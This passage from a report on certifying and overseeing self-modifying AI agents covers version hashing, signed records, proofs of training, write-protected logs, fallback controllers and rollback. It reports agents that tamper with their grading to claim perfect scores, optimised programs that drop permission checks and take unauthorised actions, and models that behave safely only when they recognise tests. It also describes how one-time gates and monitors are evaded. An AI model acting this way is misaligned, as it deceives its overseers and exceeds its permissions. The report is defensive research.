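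The rule treats the whole of δ as a possible loss, even if the real loss is tiny, which limits how far an agent can improve. With δ at 5 points and a combined measurement error of 3, the rule can't approve any further improvement to an agent that already succeeds on more than about 92% of tasks. For many security properties, 92% would be far too low. Cai and colleagues offer a second rule that measures each change's actual losses and can go beyond this limit, though small gains near a perfect score may still need more and more testing.

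### What a certificate leaves out

A certificate covers only the measure that the developer chose. In the worked example, deleting a customer's database and writing a password to a log file would each count as one unsafe action. Wu and colleagues say that their guarantee does not limit rare, catastrophic losses. A developer can set a separate limit for each serious kind of failure, but would need about 100 times as many trials to show by the same method that a failure happens in less than 0.02% of trials instead of less than 2%.

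Changes that pass separately can also be dangerous together. One update might let an agent read confidential files, and a later one might let it post to a public website. *Compositional Safety Failures in Harness Evolution* (2026) argues that an update is not the unit a safety analysis needs, because a single update can alter several lasting parts of the harness. A certificate for the whole update does not show which part affected the agent's behaviour. The tests would have to run on the complete agent after each change and include tasks that combine old and new abilities.

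To avoid testing every checkpoint, a developer could try to certify the training procedure instead. Wu and colleagues point out that this would require many separate runs and would show how the results perform on average, not that every checkpoint is good.

Statistical guarantees depend on test conditions matching the conditions of use. New customers, new tools and new kinds of attack can all create a mismatch, and attackers create one deliberately by looking for requests that fail. Even an attacker who sent 500 random requests to an agent with a 0.5% failure rate would have a 92% chance of causing at least one failure, and most attackers would do better than random. A certificate based on ordinary tasks should therefore not replace red teaming.

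Models that can recognise tests, as Claude Sonnet 4.5 could, create a similar mismatch, and running more trials does not reduce it. A changed agent that behaved safely only in tests could pass all 534 trials and still act unsafely with customers. Developers can make tests harder to recognise by building them from real sessions, and can compare test results with monitoring of live use. Neither method gives the 5% guarantee, because nobody can measure how often the agent still recognises a test.

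## What evidence can an outside assessor check?

An outside assessor can check which version of an agent acted and how that version came to be, as long as the developer records every change and something outside the agent signs the records. It is harder to check whether older test results still apply to a changed agent, or whether the agent should keep the permissions it had before. Both depend on what each change affected, and the methods for checking them are mostly prototypes or proposals.

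### Which version acted?

Suppose a recruitment agent retrains every night, and a rejected applicant complains a month after the decision. The company has used about 30 newer versions since then, so the product's name does not identify the version that rejected the applicant. *AI Identity* (2026) describes a model's identity as stable only until retraining. It also points out that a model card, a developer's description of a model, gives no cryptographic guarantee that the model in service matches it.

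A hash can identify the version if it covers the whole agent. ETSI's provision on published hashes covers only model components, but a developer can hash each part and then hash the results together:

version = H(H(weights), H(harness code), H(tools), H(memory and prompts))

H is the hash function. A change to any part produces a new version, and the four inner hashes show which part changed. If software outside the agent records the version with each logged action, an investigator can find the version that rejected the applicant. If the developer kept a copy of that version, the investigator can also rerun it on the same application.

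*Who is the 'I' in AI?* (2026) describes a hypothetical regulator that allows only version 2.1 of a model in a financial market and detects an agent secretly running 3.0-beta by its different fingerprint. This scheme assumes that fingerprints rarely change. If the model were updated as often as Composer, the regulator would have to approve nearly five new fingerprints a day.

The log also records only what the company's own software reported. Some processors can provide stronger evidence by signing a measurement of the software they have loaded, using a key that the machine's owner cannot extract. An assessor can then check the signature remotely. *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI* (Xia, Xu and Wang, 2026) describes such trusted hardware as fast, but the assessor has to trust the chip's maker and the design of its protected area.

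The timing of the measurement matters too. *Agent Trust Infrastructure (ATI)* (2026) simulates a gate that refuses to run an agent if its model, approved tools or standing instructions differ from the recorded ones. The gate checks only once, when a request first arrives, so an agent could pass, rewrite a tool halfway through the request, and then run code that nobody had measured. A gate for self-changing agents therefore has to check again whenever the harness loads a file.

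Questioning a model is a poor substitute for measuring it. In *Governable Individuals*, Qin, Luan and colleagues (2026) put 24 test questions to GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.5 Flash, two models from different companies, and both gave the same answer to every question. A longer list might distinguish these two models, but any fixed list misses changes to a model that do not affect its answers to the listed questions.

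A cryptographic proof can show that a particular model produced a particular answer, without revealing the model's weights. One academic system that Xia and colleagues review needs almost 15 minutes to prove a single pass of a model with 13 billion weights over 2,048 tokens. A commercial system, Attestable, reaches 53 tokens a second with a 31-billion-weight model on one GPU. At that speed, an agent could attach proofs to its most important decisions. The proofs would not cover the harness around the model.

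### How did that version come to be?

An attestation is a signed statement of what a component is and how it was produced. The signer uses a secret key, and anyone with the matching public key can confirm who signed it and that nobody has altered it since. The table shows an invented record of one night's retraining of the recruitment agent.

| Entry | Example | What an assessor can check |
|---|---|---|
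| Parent version | Hash 7c1e… | It matches the new version in the previous record |
| Training data | Hash of a list of 1,846 hiring decisions and their sources | The stored data still produces this hash |
| Training program | Hash of the code and settings, plus the random seed | Another team can run the same program |
| New version | Hash b09d… | It matches the files in service |
| Test result | 940 trials, none unsafe, with a hash of the test set | The tests ran on b09d…, not on another candidate |
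| Approval | Signature of the acceptance gate, or of a named person if a score crossed a limit | The signer had the authority to approve this kind of change |

Each entry in the log also includes the hash of the entry before it:

entryₖ = H(recordₖ, entryₖ₋₁)

If each record in a log stores a hash of the previous one, anyone who alters the tenth record leaves it no longer matching the hash in the eleventh. A company that controls the whole log could recalculate every later hash, so an outside party has to keep copies of some hashes. An assessor who stored the latest hash each month could detect any later change to records made before that hash was stored.

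Software developers already have frameworks for most of this evidence. SLSA (Supply-chain Levels for Software Artifacts) grades how far others can trust the record of how a program was built. The lowest level requires only that a record exist. At higher levels, the build service signs the record and keeps the signing key away from the code it is building. A self-changing agent needs that separation because, with access to the key, it could sign a false record of its own change.

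Another framework, in-toto, covers the whole sequence of steps. A project's owner signs a plan that lists the required steps and who may sign for each. Each signer records hashes of the step's inputs and outputs, so a checker can confirm that the file that passed the tests is the file that went into service. If a change skipped the tests, the record for that step would be missing.

Model-signing tools apply similar methods to weights. The developer hashes every file in a model and signs the list of hashes. An AI bill of materials can include these hashes, along with hashes of the agent's datasets and tools. A company that runs the retraining can produce all these records automatically every five hours, but an agent that edits itself on a customer's machine may have no separate build service to sign the records.

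A signature shows where a file came from and that nobody has altered it, but not that the file is safe. In Roesner and Kohno's experiments, an agent that had practised on a poisoned benchmark skipped certificate checks. A perfect set of records for that agent would have listed the benchmark, the high score and the approval of SICA's reviewers, all correctly signed. The records would have become useful once someone identified the benchmark as poisoned, because they would have shown which other agents had practised on it.

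### Can someone else repeat the change?

Signed records can be wrong if the build system is compromised, as Thompson's compiler was. In the 2000s David A. Wheeler developed a check for this called diverse double-compiling. The checker first compiles the suspect compiler's source code with an unrelated compiler. The resulting program should do what the source specifies, though its machine code will differ. The checker then uses that program to compile the same source again. If the suspect compiler came from that source, the new output should match the suspect compiler bit for bit. A hidden flaw like Thompson's would cause a mismatch, unless the unrelated compiler contained the same flaw.

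The comparison relies on compilers producing identical files from identical source, but repeating a training run rarely produces identical weights. GPUs add long lists of numbers in an order that can vary between runs, and rounding makes the result depend on that order. If a calculator keeps only three significant digits, (1000 + 4) + 4 gives 1000, but 1000 + (4 + 4) gives 1010. After thousands of steps, two runs of the same training process can produce slightly different weights, and therefore completely different hashes, even if nobody tampered with either run. Xia and colleagues note that developers can remove this hardware randomness. Several companies could then repeat the same calculation and settle any disagreement, as long as at least one of them was honest.

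An agent's edits to its own code are harder to reproduce, because language models usually produce text partly at random. But the assessor only needs to apply the recorded edit to the parent version and check that the result's hash matches the new version's. A match confirms what changed, but not why the agent proposed the change or whether a poisoned task led to it.

An assessor can check an agent's weights by replaying a sample of the training. According to *Trusting What You Cannot See* (2026), this requires a trusted hash of the starting weights, the dataset and the training settings. The developer saves checkpoints during training, and the assessor repeats some of the stretches between them. If a developer had falsified 20 of 100 stretches, replaying ten at random would have a 90% chance of including at least one of them. The chance would fall to 10% if an attacker had slipped unrecorded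 data into a single stretch. Replay is therefore better at catching a developer who skipped much of the promised training than at catching a single poisoned batch.

### What proofs of fine-tuning cost

A zero-knowledge proof lets a company show that it carried out a calculation correctly without revealing the private data involved. *Verifiable Fine-Tuning for LLMs* (2025) applies this to a record much like the one in the table. The company publishes the parent's hash, a description of the training program and a commitment to the dataset (a fingerprint that fixes the data without revealing it). The proof shows that the new weights came from that parent, program and dataset. It covers every step, so an attacker could not hide an extra batch between samples.

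Proving that training was done correctly takes a lot of computation. *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026) explains that training is harder to prove than a single answer because it runs for a long time, each step depends on the last, and much of it is random. In *zkLoRA*, Liao, Wang and colleagues (2025) proved individual training steps for models with 3 to 13 billion weights. Each step trained a small adapter on one example. Generating the proof took 122 to 249 seconds and the commitments took another 156 to 554 seconds, but checking the result took less than four seconds. Xia and colleagues estimate that a proof takes about 1,000 times as much computation as the training step. They list 17 to 31 seconds per step for *Verifiable Fine-Tuning*, on two to four GPUs.

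At 249 seconds per step, one GPU could prove only 72 steps in Composer's five-hour cycle, even leaving out the commitments. Composer's updates adjust all the weights and draw on billions of tokens, so proving each update is not yet feasible. A company that trained a small adapter on a few hundred examples each night could probably prove each update if several GPUs worked on different steps at once.

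Narrower proofs are cheaper. *Fine-Tuning Integrity for Modern Neural Networks* (2026) proves only that the difference between the old weights W₀ and the new weights W* belongs to an allowed class F:

W* − W₀ ∈ F

F can limit the overall size of the change, how many weights it affects or how complex its pattern is, but none of these restricts how much the change affects behaviour. For example, SEAL's self-edits work through a small adapter with a deliberately simple pattern, so they could satisfy a limit on complexity even if they stopped the model from ever refusing a request.

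*zkLLMPoT* (Liang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) describes how a developer can prove a model's test score to an auditor. The developer commits to a checkpoint of the model before the auditor chooses the test material, so the developer cannot adapt the model to it, and then proves that checkpoint's score. A proof for a 512-token passage took 41 to 59 seconds with models of 1.1 to 1.5 billion weights and 131 seconds with a model of 13 billion. These times cover only the main operations. If every passage needed its own proof, a test of 100 passages on the largest model would take about 3.6 hours.

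This seems the most useful approach for security, because the auditor can choose a test of refusals and the computation required does not depend on how long the training lasted. However, one version of the test measures the probability the model assigns to a given refusal, rather than whether it would refuse in conversation. The proof also applies to a rounded copy of the weights, which may behave slightly differently from the model in service.

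### Does the earlier evidence still apply?

An assurance case is a structured argument that a system has some property. It breaks a broad claim into smaller ones and attaches evidence to each. Engineers have long used assurance cases for nuclear plants and railways. For a self-changing agent, each piece of evidence also needs a list of the components it depends on. When the hash of one of those components changes, software can reopen any claims supported by that evidence.

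One example is the claim that a law firm's agent never sends client files outside the firm. The last two columns show what happens to the evidence for this claim when the agent changes.

| Evidence | Depends on | After the weights change | After the agent writes a tool |
|---|---|---|---|
| Proof that a network filter blocks unapproved addresses | The filter's code and settings | Still applies | Still applies if the tool's traffic goes through the filter |
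| Review of the agent's tools | The tools | Still applies | The new tool needs a review |
| Tests of the model's refusals | The weights and prompts | Repeat | Probably still applies |
| Expert attacks on the complete agent | Everything | Repeat | Repeat |

Software that reopens a claim when one of its listed dependencies changes saves an assessor from repeating every test. However, the most realistic test becomes out of date with every change to the agent, so the developer would need a rule for how long the agent may run while the claim supported by that test is open. An incomplete list of dependencies is a greater danger, because the software would then leave a claim closed when it should reopen it.

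Assurance cases are well established for systems that rarely change, but methods for reopening them automatically are much less mature. In *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models*, Zheng, Ruchkin and colleagues (2026) recommend giving the specifications behind such evidence their own versions and updating them along with the model, its training data and what people learn from its use. They write about vehicles and robots, and still list certification over a system's whole life as a research challenge.

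*Toward Continuous Assurance for the Democratization of AI Agent Creation in Industry* (Levy and Berger, 2026) presents a framework, with a small prototype, for checking agents that office staff build without programming. The work grew out of a question from the legal department of an aerospace company, where nobody could say who would notice if an agent stopped working properly. The framework lists an agent's dependencies and the conditions it must meet, and repeats the checks on a schedule or after a relevant change.

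The prototype reached the expected decision in all six scenarios that the researchers wrote. Where it had no access to an agent's private settings, it marked them "not externally verifiable", a label that human assessors could usefully adopt. But the prototype is a customised chatbot and cannot run on a schedule without other software. Its provider could also change the underlying model, so its own behaviour may drift too.

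### Certificates that never stop being checked

Under continuous certification, approval would last only while the checks continue, rather than being granted on a particular date. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative suggests giving regulators a real-time view of a model's behaviour and having evaluators state how long they expect their results to stay valid. It offers this as a direction for policy and does not describe a working scheme.

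In July 2026 Mayoral-Vilches made a more detailed proposal for the Cyber Resilience Act. A defensive AI agent, supervised by people, would keep probing a product with current attack methods and help fix the flaws it found. The certificate would state that the product was enrolled in this process. Regulators would maintain a description of what attackers can currently do, and a large enough advance in attackers' capabilities would reopen the assessment even if the product had not changed.

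The proposal mainly addresses attackers' growing ability and explicitly leaves aside the security of AI systems as products. In trials on two robots, the defensive agent cut the share of attack goals that an attacking agent achieved from 79% to 14% on a humanoid and from 75% to 8% on a lawn mower. These results are promising for continuous defence, but they do not show whether the same process would detect that a product had weakened its own security. Mayoral-Vilches also accepts that the defensive agent would be a new target, and it would need to be assessed too.

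### Looking inside the model

For agents that retrain their weights, the Oxford essay also suggests checking whether the parts of the model responsible for refusals are still intact. Researchers in interpretability, the study of how a model's internal calculations produce its behaviour, look for "features", which are patterns of activity linked to particular concepts or actions. If 50 features were responsible for refusals, software could examine those 50 after every update instead of trying thousands of harmful requests. This check might also detect a decline before the model's answers changed.

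Tracking a model's internal features as it learns is still a research goal. According to the essay, existing methods mostly describe a fixed model, and nobody has mature tools for this. Training could move a feature and set off a false alarm. Missing a real problem is more serious. If *When Safety Routing Breaks* is right, ordinary training can damage the route from recognising a harmful request to refusing it, and a monitor that watched only the recognition would miss the damage. Such a monitor would also miss a dangerous new tool, because writing one doesn't change the weights. For now, an assessor should treat a change in a known feature as a reason to test again, but should not treat an unchanged feature as proof of safety.

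### Should the agent's permissions carry over?

*Design Tenets for Agent Identity Management Systems* (Booth et al., 2026), a post NIST published in October 2026, sets out ten design principles for agent identity. Biometric Update's *NIST sets 10 principles for AI agent identity and authorization* summarises them. Each agent should have its own accountable identity, traceable to whoever launched it. Its access should be minimal, temporary and revocable, and its permissions should be separate from what it decides to try. Its actions should be logged in a tamper-evident record that it cannot alter. NIST accepts that current standards and technology do not fully meet every principle.

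These principles allow different answers when an agent changes. NIST had asked in an earlier concept paper, *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization* (2026), how organisations should identify agents and what information an identity should include. For an agent that changes itself, the practical question is whether its credential, the digital pass that gives it access to other systems, should remain valid after its weights or code change.

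Two research systems differ on whether an agent keeps its identity when its model changes. In *Internalising the Identity Primitive* (2026), the agent's weights are calculated from its secret key, and a public blockchain checks the match every time the agent's state changes. Someone who substituted other weights would lose the identity, but presumably so would an agent that retrained itself. In *Runtime-Independent Persistent Agents* (2026), one agent kept the same identity record when its owner replaced an OpenAI model and harness with Anthropic's. This is convenient for the owner, but the record is not evidence that the new model should have the old one's access.

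Qin and colleagues propose tying the identity of a robot that keeps learning to a signed contract, which states what the robot may do, which skills and body it may have, and who may update it. The robot can learn freely within the contract, and the software logs each change. The operator must sign any grant of new powers or change of model supplier. The robot can therefore keep its identity while its weights change, without gaining authority that nobody approved.

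The contract is useful only if something enforces it. In a software test with 32 attempts to get around the limits, a monitor that judged actions by their names let through 75%, while one that tracked what each action affected let through none. Qin and colleagues, who built much of the technology they describe, say nobody has a reliable monitor for completely open-ended actions.

Even with a perfect monitor, retraining could make an agent worse at using a permission that depends on judgement. For example, the law firm's agent, which may email clients, might start attaching the wrong client's files even though its permissions have not widened. A credential tied to a version as well as a name should therefore carry over only those permissions whose supporting evidence still applies. After retraining, the agent might keep its access to a public legal database but be barred from sending email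 until it passes new tests.

Short-lived credentials would make this practical. *AI Identity* describes systems that check a program's properties before issuing it a temporary certificate. If the certificate lasted an hour and the issuer checked the agent's version each time, an unapproved version could use an old certificate for at most an hour. An hour may still be too long for an agent that can move money. That agent would need a check before each payment.

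A person also has to approve the exceptions. Qin and colleagues warn that people who have to sign off too often will start doing so without reading, and suggest lighter approval for routine changes within limits agreed in advance.

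## What should the agent be unable to change, and how can a bad change be undone?

An agent should be unable to change its own permissions, the tests that grade it, or the logs of what it does. Shah and Kathrotia make this the central safety rule of their review of self-improving harnesses. If a bad change gets through, a developer who has kept earlier copies of the agent can restore one. Restoring a copy does not recall emails the agent has sent or clean up data the bad version produced.

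### Permissions, grading and logs

| Part left exposed | What goes wrong | Protection |
|---|---|---|
| Permissions | A new version gives itself files, network access or programs that its parent could not use | Software outside the agent limits each version to its parent's access |
| Grading | The agent weakens tests, hides error codes or edits the scoring script | Tests and scoring code sit in read-only storage outside the sandbox |
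| Logs | The agent alters or deletes the record of a rule it broke | The log is outside the sandbox and accepts additions but no edits |

Limiting each version to its parent's access is not enough if an agent can copy itself. In *Authorization for Self-Modifying AI Agent Populations*, Zhu and Wang (2026) give the example of an agent with a spending limit of 100 units that produces two successors. If each has the same limit as the parent, together they can spend 200. In Zhu and Wang's design, each copy instead gets a share of its parent's remaining budget. The agent cannot edit the register of versions, the ledger of budgets or the checkpoint for consequential actions. Zhu and Wang prove that combined spending stays within the original limit, provided that every consequential action goes through the checkpoint.

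Research agents often edit these parts when they can. *Auditing Harness Tampering in Self-Improving Agents* (Wang, Zhang and Shao, 2026) looked for edits that make an agent seem better than it is or that break rules about access and records. In the paper's illustration, two lines in a mostly useful change overwrite the measured accuracy with a perfect score. GPT-5.6 Luna, an AI model, checked the published records of five systems. Among them, ADAS and AFlow search for better agent designs, and ScientistOne is a research agent that edits its workspace, not its own harness.

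| System | Rounds with at least one finding | Average findings still present in the best final agent |
|---|---|---|
| ADAS | 84.6% | Not traceable |
| Hyperagents | 73.6% | 5.2 |
| Darwin Gödel Machine | 63.1% | 3.5 |
| ScientistOne | 29.6% | 1.0 |
| AFlow | 18.3% | 0.3 |

The percentages may overstate how often agents cheat. On edits the researchers planted, Luna found 75% of the bad ones and wrongly flagged 6.3% of the harmless ones. At that rate, a round with ten harmless edits would have a 48% chance of at least one false alarm. Ordinary edits may cause fewer false alarms, because the planted ones closely resembled tampering. The findings also include lesser faults, such as incomplete records. The evidence that problems persist is harder to dismiss. In Hyperagents and the Darwin Gödel Machine, flagged problems from the first ten rounds were still present in final agents after 80 to 100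 rounds.

An auditor is a useful second check but a poor substitute for write protection, which blocks edits to read-only files. Even GPT-5.6 Sol, which found the most planted edits, missed 13% of them.

### How a safeguard gets optimised away

A self-improving system tends to keep the versions that score best. Suppose a permission check blocks 2% of legitimate tasks. If the score counts only finished tasks, a version without the check scores about two points higher, so the system keeps that version. This can happen even if the agent cannot identify the check's purpose.

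Security tests do not always prevent a bad change. In *Safety Must Survive Self-Improvement*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) had language models repeatedly rewrite small programs to run more efficiently. The original program asked for permission before every protected action. A typical optimized version passed every test even though it remembered the answer and asked again only when the user's access token changed.

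The researchers then changed the rules so that someone further up the chain could withdraw permission without changing the token. After this change, 22 of 24 programs that GPT-5.6 Sol had optimised took unauthorised actions, while the original program still behaved correctly in every case. The optimisation had removed a safety margin that none of the earlier tests measured.

Written rules are also weak protection. Shah and Kathrotia tested an agent that sometimes stopped work without producing a tested change. After an optimiser added a rule against this to the agent's instructions, such stops rose from 3 to 6 in 20 tasks. When code in the harness blocked them, there were none. The samples are small, but the difference makes sense, because a model can ignore an instruction but can't exit if the code prevents it. That code was in the editable harness, so a later round could have removed it,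 and a safeguard that must survive needs to be outside the harness.

### A simple controller that can take over

Control engineers have a well-developed way to use software they cannot fully verify. In a Simplex architecture, a complex controller runs the machine while a monitor tracks the machine's condition. If the machine is about to leave a safe region, a simple, verified controller takes over. ASTM F3269, an industry standard for aircraft, calls this approach run-time assurance. Zheng and colleagues make it the bottom layer of their design for vehicles and robots that use large AI models.

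For example, a warehouse robot might learn faster routes from experience. Its backup controller only brakes. If the robot is moving at speed *v*, can slow down at rate *a*, and the monitor checks every Δ*t* seconds, the backup must take over when the distance *d* to an obstacle satisfies

d ≤ v² / (2a) + v × Δt

For a robot with a top speed of 4 metres per second, braking of 2 metres per second squared and ten checks a second, the backup takes over at 4.4 metres. The formula doesn't depend on how the robot chose its route, so the robot can retrain its route planner every night without affecting the guarantee. *Black-Box Simplex* designs, which *ADMITBench* (2026) describes briefly, extend the approach to controllers whose internals nobody can inspect.

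The less engineers can prove, the more often the backup has to intervene. If they could guarantee only half that braking, it would have to take over at 8.4 metres and would interrupt many safe journeys. In *Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction from Design-Time Identification*, Jäger, Friedrich and colleagues (2026) reduce these interruptions by switching between several backup controllers and recalculating the safe region as conditions change. Their mobile robot stayed safe when the researchers deliberately introduced faults.

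### Where the analogy fails

The robot can measure its distance from a wall, but an office agent has no comparable way to measure how close it is to leaking data. It can go from a safe state to an irreversible mistake by sending one email. According to *Robotics-Inspired Guardrails for Foundation Models in Socially Sensitive Domains* (2026), systems built on large AI models typically have neither certified operating regions nor verified fallbacks with exact rules for switching. *Operational Hallucination and Safety Drift in AI Agents* (2026) adds that these systems fail because they reason incorrectly and ignore required procedures, which a monitor built for hardware faults will not detect.

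A single monitor may also run at the wrong stage to catch some problems. *A Three-Layer Probabilistic Assume-Guarantee Architecture Is Structurally Required* (2026), a position paper, argues that different aspects of safety can first be checked at different stages. Software can compare a plan with company policy before the agent acts, but it may be unable to detect a moved file or a service outage until the work is under way.

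Stopping an agent is not always safe either. An agent that halts halfway through moving a customer database may leave both copies unusable, and stopping an agent that defends a network leaves the network exposed.

The approach still works for parts of an agent where someone can state the limit exactly. A spending cap is measurable, and refusing the payment is usually a safe fallback. The law firm's agent could fall back to saving its emails as drafts for a person to send. The approach is harder to apply to judgements about meaning. *Semantic Quorum Assurance* (2026) describes a gate for changes that agents propose to cloud systems. The gate can strictly enforce the approval procedure, but the judgement of whether a change is sensible remains probabilistic.

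### Releasing changes in stages

*The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (Roitman, 2026) recommends moving an agent's self-made changes from a sandbox to a test environment and then to human review. Software companies often add a stage in which a small share of customers gets the new version first.

That stage has to last long enough for failures to show up. Suppose a product handles 100,000 sessions a day, 1% of them go to the new version, and a bad version fails visibly once in 1,000 sessions. The company would need about 3,000 sessions, or three days, for a 95% chance of seeing at least one failure. If it replaced the version every five hours, as Cursor can with Composer, each version would get about 208 sessions and the chance would fall to 19%. A flaw that causes no visible failure, such as a skipped certificate check, could get through however long the stage lasted.

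In *Self-Healing Harness for Runtime Oversight of Agent Self-Modification*, Tayebati, Kumar and colleagues (2026) measured what a weak trial stage misses. Their agents wrote new operating rules for themselves, and software that the agents could not edit decided which to keep. Where possible, the software tested each new rule by replaying old tasks with it. It rejected 383 rules this way, 211 of which fixed the failure that prompted them but made something else worse. Where replay was impossible, the software could only watch the next three sessions for the original failure. It rejected no rules in the four runs that relied entirely on this method.

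### How far may an agent drift before someone retests it?

The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative proposes a drift limit, which triggers a new assessment when an agent has changed too much from its tested state. Test scores compared with the original baseline are a better measure of this drift than the size of a change to the weights.

A full assessment needs a trigger besides falling scores, because scores can miss a slow decline. In one of Tayebati and colleagues' runs, the agent began slightly better than an unchanged agent (by 0.017 on a scale from 0 to 1) and ended slightly worse (by 0.016). Its active rules had grown from 13 to 70, and each had passed its own check. The software also retested the whole set, but only on stored cases, and it raised an alarm only if the score on a single case fell by 0.05. In three of the other four runs with detailed records, the agent's advantage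 grew or held steady, so accumulating rules does not always do harm. Still, a developer could require a full assessment after every 20 new rules, even if scores have not fallen.

An assessor should also ask for retesting whenever a connected service changes its rules. The programs that Zhang, Wang and colleagues tested became unsafe when the permission system changed, even though the programs themselves stayed the same.

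*Continual Learning Requires Evaluating Trajectories* (Pacchiardi, Paskov and colleagues) criticises evaluators for treating AI systems as frozen and ignoring how their behaviour develops. A trend can give developers early warning. For example, if an agent must refuse at least 95% of malicious requests, and its refusal rate is 99% but falling by 0.2 percentage points a day, the developer has about 20 days to act.

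### Which version should the developer restore?

Rejecting bad proposals does not help if the version already running is bad. Zhang, Wang and colleagues gave two language models 42 faulty programs each to repair. In 14 of the 84 cases, both proposed repairs failed the tests. In all 14, keeping the current program left the fault running, while returning to the original program was safe.

An old test result is not a good enough reason to choose a version. In another experiment, 22 of 48 archives still favoured an unsafe program because it had scored well before the permission rules changed, even though each of those archives also contained a correct program. After the researchers retested the stored programs under the new rules and let the search continue, all 48 systems passed the original test suite. On new combinations of events, five still made mistakes, and three of those took unauthorised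 actions. The researchers recommend restoring the best earlier version that passes the current tests, and pausing the agent if none does.

The parts of an agent differ in what a restoration costs and what it misses:

| Part | How to restore it | What the developer loses | What may survive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harness code and tools | Load an earlier saved version | Later improvements, though engineers can reapply them one at a time | Copies in shared tool libraries |
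| Memory | Delete the bad note, or load an earlier copy of the whole memory | Nothing else if one note goes; every later note if the whole memory goes back | Later notes that the agent based on the bad one |
| Weights | Load an earlier checkpoint | Everything the model has learned since | Nothing in the weights, but the bad lesson returns if training repeats the same data |

Keeping every checkpoint takes a lot of storage. A model with 27 billion weights takes up about 54 gigabytes at two bytes per weight, so storing a year's 1,750 checkpoints would take about 95 terabytes. A company can afford that more easily than a customer whose agent retrains on an office computer.

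Errors in an agent's memory are hard to undo because later entries may repeat them. If the law firm's agent wrongly notes on Monday that a client has waived confidentiality, its summary of the case on Tuesday may include the same error, and deleting Monday's note won't correct the summary. *The Log is the Agent* (2026) proposes recording every change to an agent's rules and behaviour as an event, so that a developer can replay a run as it was before the change and see where the behaviour diverged. The paper does not test this on a self-improving agent.

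Restoring an earlier version of an agent should not restore its earlier permissions. If the agent has spent 60 units of a 100-unit budget, a copy restored from yesterday should have 40 left. In Zhu and Wang's design, the restored copy counts as a new version and regains neither spent budget nor revoked access.

The restored version is usually also the best place to start the repair. When Zhang, Wang and colleagues had three weaker models fix 42 faulty programs, 14 were still unsafe after six rounds of editing the faulty code, compared with one when the models edited the original program instead. Most of the difference came from one model, Qwen3 Coder, and stronger models had less trouble repairing the faulty code.

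### What a restored agent leaves behind

Restoring an agent to an earlier version does not undo what it has already done. Zhu and Wang explicitly exclude the reversal of completed actions from their guarantees. A company can partly remedy some actions, such as by refunding a payment or cancelling a password that the agent exposed, but it has no remedy once a confidential file has reached a competitor.

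Delays can keep more actions reversible. If a company usually detects a bad version within six hours, it could hold large payments for a day and cancel the suspicious ones. Delays wouldn't work for an agent that has to answer customers immediately, so they should apply only to actions that are both serious and hard to reverse.

Data from a bad version can also undo the repair. Suppose the recruitment agent starts rejecting good applicants in April, and managers accept most of its suggestions. The company notices in May and restores the March weights. If it then resumes training on April's hiring decisions, the model will learn to reject good applicants again. To prevent this, the company has to label each decision with the version that influenced it and leave out the affected ones. It must also check any reports, summaries or other models that used those decisions. A record of which data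 went into each version makes this check possible, but someone still has to decide how much of April's data to discard.

### What do the restrictions cost?

The available measurements suggest that limits on harness changes cost little in performance, although testing can be slow and expensive.

| Restriction | Effect on usefulness | Extra cost |
|---|---|---|
| Changing one part of the harness at a time, with a gate (Shah and Kathrotia) | Solved 16 of 40 tasks, against 17 after an unrestricted rewrite | 100 trial runs during development, against 24 |
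| Outside approval of self-written rules (Tayebati and colleagues) | Scored higher than an unchanged agent in all 16 comparisons, but clearly so in only two | 1.72 times the spending and 1.7 to 7 times the running time |
| Full testing, or a return to a version that passes (Zhang, Wang and colleagues) | Kept savings of more than 43% in running costs, with every final program correct | Testing, which the savings figure leaves out |

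In Shah and Kathrotia's experiment, the gate also made the agent cost less to run after development. The restricted agent used about 47,000 tokens per task, a tenth of what the unrestricted one used, partly because the gate had rejected a change that would have let the agent take more steps. With a stronger model, the restricted harness solved 15 tasks and the unrestricted one solved 12. These were small tests of software repair, and a gate might cost more in work where good changes affect several parts at once.

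### Should agents change their own weights at all?

Roitman says production systems should exclude self-modification. He rates an agent that writes new skills as a medium risk, one that edits its own main instructions as high, and one that updates its weights from experience as very high.

A post on the forum LessWrong, *How might continual learning affect safety and alignment?*, gives two reasons for caution about models that keep learning after release. Their goals might change, and today's safety measures would lose their "last-mover advantage". Developers now train a model to behave safely near the end of its development, so little training follows that could undo it. If the model keeps learning in use, that later learning could undo the safety training.

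One reason to allow weight changes is that users want an agent that keeps learning. As the Oxford essay points out, a coding assistant trained in January does not know about a software library released in March, and it may repeat a mistake that a customer has corrected a hundred times. A memory file can supply some of this knowledge, but the agent has to find and read the right note each time. Composer's measured gains from retraining on live use are still modest, so its users would lose little from a ban today, though the gains might grow as the method improves.

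A ban would also leave much of the risk in place. *Audit the Scaffold, Not the Checkpoint* (2026) warns against assuming that an agent with frozen weights will behave predictably, because it may still rewrite the code around the model. In the SE-Agent experiment, for example, the model refused far fewer malicious requests when only its memory had changed. The better argument for treating weights more strictly is that people can read a memory file or a tool and remove the harmful part, which is harder to do with weights.

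A ban on agents editing their own weights on a customer's computer is reasonable for now, because often nobody there keeps checkpoints or runs tests, and few products would have to change. The same ban would be excessive for a company that retrains a model itself, keeps every checkpoint, records the data behind each one and stores the tests where the model cannot reach them. Such a company could also freeze the main model and train only a small adapter. If something went wrong, detaching the adapter would restore the original model exactly, including the refusals that the assessors tested.

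## What applies inside AI companies whose models help build their successors?

The companies' own safety frameworks are the main rules for this work, along with voluntary guidance from the US government. Product standards have little effect because a company can use a model to develop the next one for months before it releases either.

The process resembles Composer's training cycle but is slower. A finished model with frozen weights writes code, prepares training data and runs experiments for its successor, while people set the goals and approve the main steps. A strict definition of self-modification would exclude this process because no model changes itself, but a model can still pass on a flaw. If it writes a filter that lets too many insecure code samples into the training data, the next model may learn from them and write a worse filter. Roesner and Kohno's small research agents passed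 on flaws in a similar way, through tools and instructions.

### How much of the work do models do?

Anthropic reported in its June 2026 statement, *When AI builds itself*, that its engineers were shipping eight times as much code per quarter as they averaged from 2021 to 2025. As of May, its model Claude had written more than 80% of the code merged into its codebase, according to HotHardware's *Claude Is Rapidly Building Its Own AI Successor*. Before February 2025, the share was in the low single digits. Anthropic's leaders put the current share above 90% if scripts and experimental code are included, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic says Claude now writes over 90% of its code*.

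Counting lines of code exaggerates how much AI models raise employees' output. In March, Anthropic asked 130 employees how much its Mythos Preview model had raised theirs. The median answer was fourfold, and the company thinks the real figure is a little lower.

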